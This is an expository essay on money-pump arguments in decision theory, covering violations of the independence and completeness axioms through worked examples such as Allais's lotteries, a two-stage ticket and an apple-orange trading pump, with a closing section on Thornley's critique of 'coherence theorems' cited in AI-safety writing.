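The proof shows that Ruth shouldn't accept every offer, but not that she should refuse the first one. Gustafsson warns against a general rule of ending such a series at the first opportunity. Suppose that before the first dollar, the exploiter lets Ruth pay him slightly less than the final fee to go away. If she took this first way out, she would pay for something she could have kept for free.

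He only sketches what she should do instead. She should consider her possible reasons for acting and discard any that would no longer convince her when the time came to act. Of the reasons that remain, she should follow one that leads to a result at least as good as any of the others would. Suppose she decides to stop at $1,000. When she gets there, nothing makes $1,000 a better place to stop than $1,001, so her reason for stopping will no longer convince her. If she followed a reason to keep going, she would end up paying the fee. But she has a lasting reason not to pay for what she could keep for free, so she refuses to pay the exploiter and walks away with A.

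If Ruth follows this advice, she leaves with nothing when she could have had $1,000 or $1 million. Her reason for not paying the exploiter is good, but it doesn't obviously justify turning down a free dollar. If $1,000 is an arbitrary place to stop because $1,001 is better, zero seems arbitrary for the same reason. Gustafsson has to treat A as special because she already has it, and his sketch doesn't explain why that should outweigh any amount of money.

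Arntzenius and colleagues treat choices without a best option differently. They think that if God let someone choose any finite length of life, there would be no answer to how long she should ask for. We could say only that two years is better than one, and three better than two. By that standard, stopping at zero is the worst of Ruth's safe choices. She would do better to pick a large number and stop there, as Quinn would advise, if she can rely on herself to refuse the next dollar even though she has no reason to refuse that dollar rather than another.

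## Risky choices: paying to avoid a later offer you would accept

A person whose preferences contain no cycle can still pay for something she could have kept for free, even in a short series of offers, if some outcomes depend on chance. This can happen when her preferences violate independence, the principle that if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble that might give you A to the same gamble with B in place of A.

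According to Independence, adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options should not change which one you prefer. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee. One ticket gives you an even chance of tea, another gives you an even chance of coffee, and both give you water if you lose. Independence requires you to prefer the first ticket, because if you get water, it makes no difference which ticket you took.

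Independence is an axiom of expected utility theory. According to this theory, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that a rational person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.

### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a challenge to independence. Imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The table shows what each ticket pays in four lotteries.

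| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| L2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| L3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| L4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer L1 to L2, because they would rather be sure of a million. They also prefer L4 to L3, because they will probably win nothing in either case and $5 million is a much better prize. But L1 and L2 differ only in the first eleven tickets, and they differ there exactly as L3 and L4 do. On the other 89 tickets, L1 and L2 both pay a million, and L3 and L4 both pay nothing, so those tickets shouldn't affect either comparison.

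No utilities fit both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. If someone prefers L1, then u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5). If she also prefers L4, then 0.10 u(5) > 0.11 u(1), which contradicts the first inequality.

One defence is that drawing ticket 1 in L2 would be especially painful, because you would have given up a certain million. If you care about that pain, "nothing, after giving up a certain million" is a worse outcome than "nothing", and your preferences don't violate independence. This defence doesn't cover people who would still prefer L1 and L4 if the money went to a hospital and they never found out which ticket was drawn. They care about the risk itself rather than about avoiding disappointment.

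### A ticket drawn in two stages

*Money-Pump Arguments* uses a simpler pair of preferences. Clara prefers $1 million for sure to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because she might get nothing either way. Adding a one-third chance of getting nothing to each option in the first pair gives the second pair.

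Clara holds a ticket with a one-in-three chance of winning $3 million. The draw has two stages. The ticket has a two-in-three chance of surviving the first stage, and if it survives, a coin toss decides whether she wins. A dealer tells her that if the ticket survives, he will offer her $1 million for it before the toss. He will agree not to make the offer if she pays him $1,000 now.

```
now --+-- pay $1,000      1/3 chance of $3M, minus $1,000
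      |
      +-- don't pay -- stage 1 --+-- fails (1/3)     nothing
                                 |
                                 +-- survives (2/3) --+-- sell   $1M

+-- keep   1/2 chance of $3M
```

Clara first predicts that if the ticket survived, she would sell it, because she prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million. Refusing to pay would therefore give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She prefers her present ticket to that, even after a $1,000 fee, so she pays.

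The next table shows how each course of action would turn out. Each column has a probability of one third.

| What Clara does | Ticket fails | Ticket survives, loses the toss | Ticket survives, wins the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $2,999,000 |
| Doesn't pay, keeps the ticket | 0 | 0 | $3,000,000 |
| Doesn't pay, sells the ticket | 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The first row is $1,000 worse than the second in every column. When Clara paid, she knew she could get the outcomes in the second row just by turning the dealer away twice.

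A naive Clara would pay no fees. She would plan to keep the ticket, then change her mind after the first stage and sell it. As in the Upfront Money Pump, only someone with foresight pays. But foresight would have helped Clara if she had started with the two-in-three chance of $1 million. A dealer could then charge her to swap it for the $3 million ticket, and charge her again to swap back if the ticket survived the first stage. A naive Clara would pay at least once and probably twice, while a sophisticated Clara would refuse the first trade because she would expect to swap back.

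The pump works on anyone whose preference reverses as Clara's does, and it can be extended to someone who is indifferent in the second choice. Suppose her brother also prefers the certain $1 million to the even chance of $3 million, but is indifferent between a two-in-three chance of $1 million and a one-in-three chance of $3 million. If we reduce the $1 million prize by a dollar, he still prefers a certain $999,999 to the even chance of $3 million. But a two-in-three chance of $999,999 is slightly worse than the same chance of $1 million, so he now prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million, as Clara does. This step assumes that his preferences are transitive and that a gamble with a slightly worse prize is a worse gamble. The original pump needs neither assumption.

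### What does the $1,000 buy?

Clara can say that her payment was useful, because without it she would have ended up with a gamble she likes less. The dealer wasn't bluffing, since he would have been glad to pay $1 million for an even chance of $3 million. Her $1,000 looks much like the $5 Priya was willing to pay to stop a dealer from tempting her.

But Priya paid because her preferences would change as the date approached. Clara ranks the same gambles in the same order throughout, and learns only that the ticket has survived. At the start, she prefers keeping the ticket as a policy for the whole draw. But she also thinks then that if the ticket survives, she should take the million, and she doesn't regard that as a lapse. So it is hard to explain her payment as protection against a later change in her preferences.

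Clara's position is also odd because she now prefers the plan of keeping the ticket, though she knows that neither result will give her a reason to be glad she kept it. If the ticket fails, it makes no difference whether she had planned to sell. If it survives, she will prefer selling. A defender of expected utility theory thinks this is her mistake, but Clara thinks it is just what caring about a plan's overall risk involves, since neither result contains that risk on its own.

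The comparison with a commitment device is less helpful in a second pump from *Money-Pump Arguments*, which works directly on Allais's lotteries. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone gets L3 (heads) or L2 (tails). After the toss, a dealer will let her swap L3 for L4, or L2 for L1, for $2. With the usual Allais preferences, she would accept either swap. Yet the two swaps together leave her chances exactly as they were:

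| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss, without swaps | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Before the toss, with swaps | 5% | 50% | 45% |

If the dealer asks for $1 now to leave her alone, she pays it, because otherwise she will end up with the same chances and $2 less. Clara got a gamble she preferred to the one she would otherwise have had, but this woman's dollar buys only protection from a larger fee that she would later pay willingly. A defender of the Allais preferences does better to deny that such a loss shows irrationality than to call the payment a good purchase.

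### Refusing free information

The same preferences can lead Clara to turn down free information. Suppose she can choose between a ticket that pays $3 million and one that pays $1 million. Both depend on the same first stage. If it goes well, the $1 million ticket pays for certain, and the $3 million ticket pays only if she wins a coin toss. She would choose the $3 million ticket now. A friend offers to tell her the result of the first stage before she decides.

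If her friend tells her the news and it is good, she will take the certain million. If it is bad, her choice won't matter. Accepting the offer to hear the news therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, the probability that the news is good. She prefers the gamble she would choose without hearing it, so she asks her friend not to tell her and would pay a little to make sure.

An expected utility maximizer never has this reason to avoid information. As Jaffray (1998) explains in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, information that arrives before a decision only adds to the plans a person can follow, because she is free to ignore it. Nobody would stop Clara from ignoring it either, but she refuses the information because she predicts that she won't ignore it.

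Jaffray shows that aversion to unknown odds can have a similar effect. A man who dislikes unknown odds is betting on Elga and Gustafsson's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Before a coin is tossed, he can take a $1 bonus and a bet that pays $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow. The toss cancels out the unknown proportions, so his chance of winning is exactly one third. Or he can wait for the toss and then either bet on red with no bonus, or take a $2 bonus and bet on black after heads or yellow after tails. After the toss, black and yellow both have unknown odds, so he would choose red. He therefore expects waiting to give him a one-third chance of $100 with no bonus, and he takes the earlier bet with $1. If he had waited and then followed the coin, he would have had the same bet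 with $2.

Hill (2020) argues that the usual treatments of such cases misstate what consistency over time requires, and that a better statement removes the conflict with preferences like these. On his account, people who dislike unknown odds turn down information only when it has an opportunity cost. One could say something similar about Clara, who pays no money for the news but loses the chance to settle on a ticket before hearing it. Whether that loss counts as a real opportunity cost depends on whether we accept her inability to ignore the news as a fact about her situation or treat it as a fault in her preferences.

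People also avoid information for reasons that have nothing to do with independence. Someone may leave an exam result unopened over the weekend because she enjoys hoping. Faria da Costa argues that decision theorists can represent people who care when uncertainty ends, without treating them as inconsistent, by making time an explicit part of their models. But Clara would be happy to hear the result as soon as she had chosen, so she isn't trying to prolong her hopes.

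### Hammond's argument from trees

Clara's reasons for paying and for avoiding information depend on when she has to choose. The economist Peter Hammond thought that this shouldn't matter. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), he derived independence from general conditions on behaviour in decision trees, without using an exploiter. Two of the conditions do most of the work:

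- At each node, a person behaves as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- The results she may end up with depend only on which results the tree makes available, and not on its shape.

The first is a form of separability. Here is how the two conditions together rule out Clara's preferences.

1. If she must choose between the two tickets before the first stage, she takes the one-in-three chance of $3 million.
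2. Now suppose she chooses only if the first stage goes well. The tree has a different shape, but it makes the same two gambles available, so by the second condition she must again end up with the one-in-three chance of $3 million.
3. By the first condition, she chooses after the first stage as she would between a certain million and an even chance of $3 million. She takes the million.
4. She then ends up with the two-in-three chance of $1 million, which contradicts step 2.

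Hammond also showed that any behaviour meeting his conditions must reveal a complete and transitive ranking. If small changes in probability never produce a sudden jump in preference, the person must maximize expected utility. In a 2022 paper, Hammond calls a person's preferences "prerational" if, roughly, planning by them avoids consequences she can predict she will regret. He proves that such preferences must be complete, transitive and independent.

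A critic can reject either condition. A resolute Clara violates the first, because she keeps the ticket after the first stage to stick to her plan. A sophisticated Clara violates the second, because she ends up with different gambles depending on when she chooses. Etchart (2002) argues more generally that someone who gives up independence can remain consistent over time once we drop certain hidden assumptions.

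The second condition is easier to doubt because it ignores what a person can rely on herself to do, though it sounds like the harmless idea that only consequences matter. Nora would have sat the exam if she could have settled the whole Saturday at noon, but she stayed at home because she had to choose in two steps. The shape of the tree made a difference to her, even though we had no complaint about how she ranked the outcomes at any one time. Hammond's defenders can answer that Nora's tastes changed during the day, and that a person whose tastes don't change has no such excuse. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend again on the difference between Clara and Priya, which Hammond's conditions were supposed to make unnecessary.

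The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* goes further in rejecting independence. It compares the axiom with Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to justify before they found that geometry could do without it. Readers agreed that decision theory without independence is possible, but some objected to the claim that a sophisticated chooser who violates independence would be safe from money pumps. Clara's case shows that such a chooser may settle for a plan that is worse than another whatever happens.

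### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina rejects Hammond's first condition. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), he imagines a mother with two children and one treat that she can't divide. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either of them outright. She tosses the coin. The child who loses points out that the mother prefers a toss to handing over the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because that child has already had a chance.

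If the mother ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, and agree again after every later toss. Machina thinks Clara can reason in the same way. If her ticket survives, she has already borne a one-in-three risk of getting nothing, and that risk remains part of the gamble she took. She should therefore still compare a one-in-three chance of $3 million with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and keep the ticket. She then has no reason to pay the dealer or avoid her friend's news.

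The mother's choice seems reasonable, but her case may not help defend Clara. "She got the treat after a fair toss" and "she got the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and a decent parent may care about the difference. If we describe the outcomes this way, the mother can ignore everything that is no longer available and still refuse a second toss. Clara, however, cares about money, and a million dollars buys the same things whether or not she went through a risky first stage to get it. Gustafsson would call the risk she has survived a sunk cost.

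Machina also needs to say which past risks Clara should count in her present decision. Suppose a stranger who took no part in the first stage holds a ticket that pays $3 million on the same coin toss. He has Clara's tastes, and the dealer offers him $1 million for it. He sells and Clara doesn't, although they face the same choice. If the risk she ran an hour ago matters, it is unclear why the risks she ran crossing the road as a child don't. Once she includes enough of them, a guaranteed million is only a small part of an enormous gamble, and she no longer has any special reason to want certainty.

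Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain cases like the mother's differently. They think people may reasonably care about chances for their own sake, and that each increase in a chance is often worth less than the one before. Suppose a guaranteed treat is worth 1 to a child and an even chance of it is worth 0.7. Tossing a coin between two children then provides 1.4 in total, while simply giving the treat to one of them provides 1. The same attitude explains why the man with the urn prefers known odds, because they give him a middling chance instead of one that might be anything from very good to very bad.

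On this view, a plan that includes a toss gives people something that a list of the final results leaves out. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that someone who cares about this need not be inconsistent over time, and that consistency arguments don't show the concern to be irrational. They accept that such a person may avoid information. If the mother learned in advance how the coin would land, tossing it would be the same as choosing a child.

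This defence is better than the appeal to past risks because it rests on something the person cares about. Clara can use it only if she herself values chances in this way, rather than only as a means of getting money.

### Can Clara accept the cost?

The philosopher Lara Buchak argued in 2013 that caring about overall risk is rational even for someone who wants only good outcomes. Utilities and probabilities don't determine how much weight a person should give a gamble's worst results relative to its best. Her theory values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst result. It then adds the gain in utility from each result to the next better one, multiplied by a weight r(*p*), where *p* is the probability of getting at least the better result. If r(*p*) equals *p*, this is expected utility theory. A cautious person gives a gain less weight than its probability unless the gain is certain.

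Suppose Clara's utilities for nothing, $1 million and $3 million are 0, 1 and 2.8, and her weights follow the formula r(*p*) = *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Gamble | Probability of the prize | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million for sure | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Even chance of $3 million | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.93 |
| Two-in-three chance of $1 million | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| One-in-three chance of $3 million | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.56 |

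These values produce her preferences. With the same utilities, an expected utility maximizer would take the gamble on $3 million both times.

Buchak accepts that such a person will sometimes turn down free information or pay to bind herself, but denies that this makes the attitude irrational. Clara can say that $1,000 is a small price for a gamble whose overall distribution of outcomes she prefers, and that a person who never paid such a price would have to stop caring about the overall distribution.

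How much she loses depends on the decisions she faces. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) study how people divide their money between spending and investment over time, using models that separate attitudes to time from attitudes to risk. They find conditions under which people carry out their plans and don't care whether they learn about a risk sooner or later. Even when these conditions fail by realistic amounts, the inconsistency can be surprisingly small. This supports the claim that the losses are often bearable, but it doesn't answer Gustafsson, for whom a single possible case of exploitation is enough.

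It is also unclear how much "overall" covers. If Clara faced a hundred independent even chances of $3 million, she would be more than 99.9 per cent likely to win at least 34 of them. That would give her at least $102 million, compared with $100 million from taking a certain million each time. Seen together, the gambles hardly look risky. So what Clara should do under Buchak's advice to attend to the whole gamble may depend on how much of her life she counts as one gamble, and she has to decide that before she can apply the theory.

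Jaffray looks for a less demanding remedy, in which a person's successive selves cooperate a little. At a minimum, each refuses any step that doesn't belong to at least one undominated plan, meaning a plan that no other plan matches or beats whatever happens. Under this rule, Clara may not pay the $1,000 and could never pay to avoid information, but she may sell the ticket later, because selling belongs to a plan that does better in one of the three columns. She keeps the $1,000 but ends up with the gamble she was willing to pay it to avoid. Jaffray also shows that in more complicated trees, people who follow this rule can still end up with a dominated plan, so their selves would have to cooperate more closely.

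### Giving up independence or giving up a complete ranking

One can weaken expected utility theory by dropping independence, as Machina and Buchak do, or by dropping the requirement that a person be able to rank every pair of options. In 1988 Teddy Seidenfeld argued that dropping independence has worse consequences.

His argument concerns replacing a later option with one that the person considers equally good. Suppose a guaranteed $900,000 has a utility of 0.93 for Clara, so she is indifferent between it and the even chance of $3 million. If we change her ticket so that it pays $900,000 whenever it survives the first stage, she should have no complaint, because she is indifferent between the two tickets at the only point where they differ. Yet by her own weights the old ticket is worth 0.56 and the new one about 0.47, so she would pay to prevent a change that she wouldn't mind when it took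 effect.

Someone who keeps independence but leaves some options unranked avoids this problem. If she is indifferent between two later options, swapping one for the other never makes her plan worse. If she can't rank them, she doesn't consider them equal, so she has no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

Clara can reply that two options may be equally good on their own but contribute differently to a larger gamble, just as two colours may be equally attractive but only one may suit the room. This is consistent, but it amounts to restating her rejection of independence, so it won't persuade anyone who shares Seidenfeld's worry. Gustafsson poses a more serious challenge to Seidenfeld's comparison. He argues that a person who can't rank all her options, as the alternative Seidenfeld favours allows, is open to a money pump too, although his argument needs stronger assumptions about how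 she should guard against choices she might later make.

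## Options that cannot be ranked: money pumps for incomplete preferences

Mr. S. pays because he prefers each of his contracts to one of the others. A person who can't rank two options has no preference to go by when she must choose between them. She may lose money in a series of offers, but she may also lose nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether a merely possible loss counts against her rationality, and whether a careful person would pay to rule it out.

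### An apple and an orange

Mina can have an apple (A) or an orange (B). She doesn't prefer either, but she doesn't find them equally good, so she has a preferential gap. This violates completeness, the axiom of expected utility theory which says that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good.

A single choice wouldn't reveal the gap, because someone indifferent might also take either fruit. A small payment can reveal it. Let A⁻ be the apple minus ten cents. If Mina were indifferent between the apple and the orange, she would take the orange over A⁻. With a gap, she may be as undecided between A⁻ and the orange as she was before. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) gives a clearer pair of examples. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a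 Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg.

Having a gap is also different from never having thought about the question. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them. He likens this to a calculator, which can work out sums whose answers it doesn't store. Mina's preferences can therefore be complete even if she has never considered some pairs of fruits, as long as she would reach a ranking whenever she compared two.

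### Two trades that lose ten cents

Mina has the apple. A fruit seller tells her that he will offer her the orange for it and, if she accepts, will then offer her A⁻ for the orange. Thornley credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who suggested it in 1997.

```
offer 1:      offer 2:
B for A       A⁻ for B

start --+-- yes ----+-- yes    A⁻
        |           +-- no     B
        +-- no                 A
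```

Mina doesn't prefer the apple to the orange, so she may trade her apple for the orange. She doesn't prefer the orange to A⁻ (the apple and ten cents less), so she may then trade the orange for A⁻. She would then have her apple back and ten cents less, although she knew about both offers from the start. If she were indifferent between the fruits, she would refuse the second trade, because she would prefer the orange to A⁻.

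But her preferences don't require her to accept either trade. If she tossed a coin each time, she would keep the apple half the time, end up with the orange a quarter of the time, and pay a quarter of the time. The seller can't rely on making money, since he may just exchange one fruit for another. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing and agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone.

He still thinks Mina is irrational if she takes both trades, because she knowingly pays for something she could have kept for free. She could avoid this by cautiously refusing the orange at the start. Or she could accept the orange, remember the apple she gave up, and refuse A⁻.

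### Caution: refusing the orange

The case for refusing the first trade is that it could leave Mina worse off, with no chance of getting her anything she prefers to what she has. If she keeps the apple, she has A. If she accepts the orange, she may finish with B, which she doesn't prefer to A, or with A⁻, which is worse than A.

Gustafsson turns this into a general rule, which he calls precautionary backward induction. Suppose that one option could lead, through later choices that are not irrational, to a result worse than some possible result of a second option. Suppose also that no possible result of the second option is worse than any possible result of the first. Then it is irrational to choose the first over the second. For trees like Mina's, he also derives the need for caution from other principles:

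1. Taking both trades is irrational.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the person's beliefs and preferences are not at fault, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. By separability, accepting A⁻ is not irrational, because Mina can then have only A⁻ or B and doesn't prefer B.
4. So if she takes both trades, her mistake is accepting the orange.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she actually does afterwards. So accepting the orange is irrational even if she goes on to keep it.

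Philosophers who blame the self-torturer's whole series of choices, but no single choice in it, would reject the second premise. Gustafsson answers that this verdict would be useless in practice, because people act at particular moments and it would never forbid what they do at any of them. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne made much the same point about Eve and her apple, but they concluded that we shouldn't condemn a series of sensible choices, which amounts to rejecting the first premise.

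Caution is also harder to defend when Mina knows what she will do. Suppose she is certain she would keep the orange, because she always refuses a second trade on the same day. The rule still forbids the first trade, even though she considers the orange no worse than her apple. She has to refuse even if the chance that she will buy back the apple is one in a million, whereas Owen could accept his first drink if he was unlikely to have several more.

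Gustafsson replies that his derivation includes no assumption about how confident Mina is. He suspects that people find the objection convincing because they think it would be irrational for her to depart from her usual habit, a view that separability rules out. But a critic can accept separability and question the first premise. If Mina has excellent evidence that she will keep the orange and then surprises herself by taking A⁻, her first choice was reasonable given what she believed. Her second didn't go against any of her preferences, so her loss looks more like the result of a failed prediction than of irrationality.

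### Memory: refusing to buy the apple back

Thornley proposes the other way out, which is that an agent who has turned down an option should never later choose something she likes less than it. Mina may keep the apple or swap it for the orange, but once she has swapped, she refuses A⁻ because she turned down A. She ends up with one of the two fruits and all her money.

Thornley argues that this rule never requires a person to act against her preferences, as long as she knows which offers are coming, can predict her later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose she turned down X earlier and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. This would make her act against her preferences only if she preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, she would also prefer X to Z, so both remaining options would be worse than X. Foreseeing this, she would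 have chosen X and never faced the choice between Y and Z.

Mina can use this argument, but Mr. S. can't because his preferences aren't transitive. Thornley says the rule protects people like Mina from every money pump that depends on gaps in their preferences.

One could also avoid the two-trade pump by refusing every trade that isn't a clear improvement. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, recall an agent who won't swap an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Wentworth once thought such an agent need not do badly, but he and Lorell now hold that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy beats. Suppose the seller in Mina's pump will instead offer the orange for her apple, and then the apple plus ten cents for the orange. If she refuses the orange because it isn't an improvement, she misses out on ten cents.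 Thornley's rule allows her to accept both trades, though it doesn't tell her that she should.

### Is the apple a sunk cost?

Gustafsson thinks that someone who relies on memory in this way gives weight to something that no longer matters. Once Mina holds the orange, she can no longer get the free apple. Suppose Leo has the same tastes and also holds an orange, but has never been offered an apple. The seller offers each of them A⁻. Thornley's rule allows Leo to accept and forbids Mina to, although they can get the same things. This violates separability, and it resembles staying at a boring play because you paid for the ticket.

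But the man at the play would prefer to leave, and he spends a dull evening because of money he can't get back. Mina never takes the option she likes less. She has to choose between the orange and A⁻ somehow, and everyone agrees that she may choose the orange. If she bases her choice on the lost apple, she gives up nothing she prefers, and she can be sure she won't pay for her own fruit.

Gustafsson thinks she may keep the orange but isn't required to, which is also what he said about sticking to a plan when you have no preference against it. One could argue that she must keep it if her earlier choices were rational, because accepting the orange was rational only if she was going to keep it. Gustafsson replies that she has no reason to care now whether that choice was rational. If accepting the orange was a mistake, she can't undo it by refusing A⁻.

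Whether this reply matters depends on what we want to know. Thornley asks whether capable agents with gaps in their preferences will lose money, and a habit that protects them, even an optional one, shows that they need not. Gustafsson asks whether the gaps are irrational. The two-trade pump still gives his case little support, because a person with gaps can escape it in either of two permissible ways. He needs a pump in which she is required to pay.

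### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson first considers a tree in which caution doesn't help Mina choose. She must decide whether her later choice will be between A⁻ and B or between A and B⁻, where B⁻ is the orange minus ten cents. Whichever she picks, she may pay for a fruit she could have had for free if she had picked the other. But as in the two-trade pump, the seller may only exchange fruit and make no money.

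In the Precaution Money Pump, Mina pays because she is cautious. She can't rank an apple against an orange when either one costs up to twenty cents more than the other. Let A⁻⁻ be the apple minus twenty cents. The seller makes up to four offers for Mina's apple and stops as soon as she accepts one.

```
offer 1:     offer 2:      offer 3:     offer 4:
A⁻ for A     A⁻⁻ for A     B for A      B⁻ for A

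start --+-- yes                                      A⁻
        +-- no ----+-- yes                           A⁻⁻
                   +-- no ----+-- yes                B
                              +-- no ----+-- yes     B⁻

+-- no      A
```

Mina reasons backward from the end. At the fourth offer she could keep A or take B⁻, and since she can't rank them, she might do either. So if she refuses B at the third offer, she might end up with B⁻, which is worse than B. She couldn't end up with anything she prefers to B, so caution requires her to take it.

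At the second offer, she is therefore in effect choosing between A⁻⁻ and B. She can't rank these, so she might take either. At the first offer, refusing A⁻ might leave her with A⁻⁻, which is worse, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻. To be cautious, she must accept A⁻. She pays ten cents for her own apple, which she could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

This is much like the Upfront Money Pump, except that Mr. S. pays because he predicts a choice he would make, and Mina pays because of choices she only might make. Gustafsson again shows that the argument doesn't rely on her trusting herself after a mistake:

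1. Suppose Mina could reach the fourth offer without choosing irrationally. She might then take B⁻, so refusing B was irrational after all. At least one of her first three refusals must therefore be irrational.
2. Suppose she could reach the third offer without choosing irrationally. By step 1, refusing B would be irrational, so she would take it. At the second offer she might then take either A⁻⁻ or B, which makes refusing A⁻ irrational and contradicts the supposition.
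3. Suppose she could reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. By step 2, refusing A⁻⁻ would be irrational, so she would take it. But she prefers A⁻ to A⁻⁻, so refusing A⁻ was irrational, which is another contradiction.

So she has to accept A⁻. If she can't rank the fruits even when the price differs by much more, the seller can add more rounds before these four and charge her a large sum.

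### The premises, and which to doubt

The argument needs more premises than the pump for cyclic preferences.

| Premise of the Precaution Money Pump | Also needed against cycles? |
|---|---|
| A rational person predicts her later choices by backward induction, at least where she can arrive without a mistake. | Yes |
| It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept by walking away. | Yes |
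| Preferences that force such a violation in one possible situation are irrational in all. | Yes |
| The series of offers is possible. | Yes |
| Separability holds. | Yes |
| A gap survives some small cost on at least one side. | No |
| If it does so on one side, it does so on the other. | No |
| Swapping A for B and then B for A⁻ is irrational. | No |
| An irrational series contains an irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences are at fault. | No |
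| Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person in fact does later. | No |

Gustafsson treats the premise about a small cost on one side as part of what he means by a gap. Without it, he says, completeness would have no practical content, because someone with a gap wherever an expected utility maximizer was indifferent would be no easier to exploit. The last three premises serve only to support caution, so one could assume caution directly instead.

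The premise about costs on both sides looks doubtful at the edge of a gap. Suppose Mina would prefer the apple as soon as the orange cost a cent, but would prefer the orange only if the apple cost more than fifty cents. She would then keep A at the fourth offer, and the pump would fail. But this hardly protects her, because the seller can wait until she holds an apple on which she still owes twenty cents. If she cares only about the difference in price, adding ten cents to the cost of either fruit leaves this pair unranked, so he can start the pump there.

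Separability is a more serious weakness here than in the case of cycles. To keep his professorship, a resolute Mr. S. has to refuse a contract he prefers. Mina can depart from separability without refusing anything she prefers, so one could agree with Gustafsson about Mr. S. and still allow Mina to remember the orange she turned down. If she remembers it, she refuses B⁻ at the fourth offer. Refusing B is then safe, so she has no reason to pay in advance.

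The demand for caution is the most doubtful premise, because a person could reject it without rejecting separability. Gustafsson himself says that the rationality of a choice may depend on what the person believes she will do later. If Mina is certain that she would never take B⁻ after turning down B, and she could easily avoid doing so, it is strange to require her to pay ten cents in case she does.

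### A rule that looks both ways

Thornley's rule, as he words it, doesn't always stop Mina from paying in the Precaution Money Pump. When the seller offers A⁻, she hasn't turned anything down yet, so the rule doesn't forbid her to accept. If she expects to take the orange later, she is choosing between A⁻ and B, and she may pay. To avoid this, she also needs to look ahead at what she could still have for free.

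Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, combines the two. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, a person considers all the plans still open to her and rejects any whose result she likes less than another's. She also rejects any plan whose result she considers exactly as good as that of a plan already rejected. She may then pick any remaining plan that no other remaining plan would have beaten at an earlier point.

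At the first offer, Mina rules out A⁻ and A⁻⁻ because she prefers A, and B⁻ because she prefers B. She may therefore aim for A or B, and either way she refuses to pay. If she gets to the fourth offer, A and B⁻ are both still open and she prefers neither to the other. But she takes her earlier options into account, and keeps A because it was acceptable from the start, whereas B⁻ was worse than B.

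| How Mina chooses | Two-trade pump | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | A | A⁻ |
| Thornley's rule alone | A or B | A, B or A⁻ |
| Petersen's rule | A or B | A or B |

The rule also prevents the mistake of the stubborn trader. If Mina can either keep her apple or go on to a choice between an orange and the apple plus ten cents, she crosses out keeping the apple and goes on.

Petersen proves that the rule works for naive and sophisticated choosers. A naive chooser normally risks abandoning her plan, but under this rule any plan she finds acceptable now stays acceptable as she carries it out. This also holds when chance plays a part, provided the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. A sophisticated chooser can't predict a single result when several later choices are acceptable, so she works through the tree once for each of them and compares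 the answers. That procedure alone doesn't guarantee that she avoids a result worse than another she could have had, but Petersen shows that it does when combined with his rule. He gives no separate proof for resolute choosers, because a resolute chooser keeps to a plan that was good at the start.

His results require that no cycle of preferences contain a strict preference, so they do not help Mr. S. Gustafsson can also raise the same objection to the rule as he does to Thornley's, since it depends on plans that are no longer open.

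### What the theorems leave open

Thornley proposed his rule as part of a broader criticism. Writers on AI safety had often claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a strategy that is worse than another. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none shows this. The best-known is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's proof that a person's preferences fit expected utility theory exactly when they satisfy axioms such as completeness and transitivity, which isn't a result about losses. Dutch book arguments are about sure losses, but they restrict a person's beliefs, not her preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about inferior policies, but it assumes completeness.

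This shows that money-pump arguments, which aim to show that the axioms are requirements of rationality, depend on premises someone can reject, such as those about gaps. It doesn't refute the arguments. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness, and so fail if the argument for completeness does. This is true of the full versions of transitivity and independence. But the lists of assumptions in *Money-Pump Arguments* show that neither the pump for cycles nor the one for reversals like Clara's uses completeness. Mina's defence therefore doesn't weaken the case against Mr. S.

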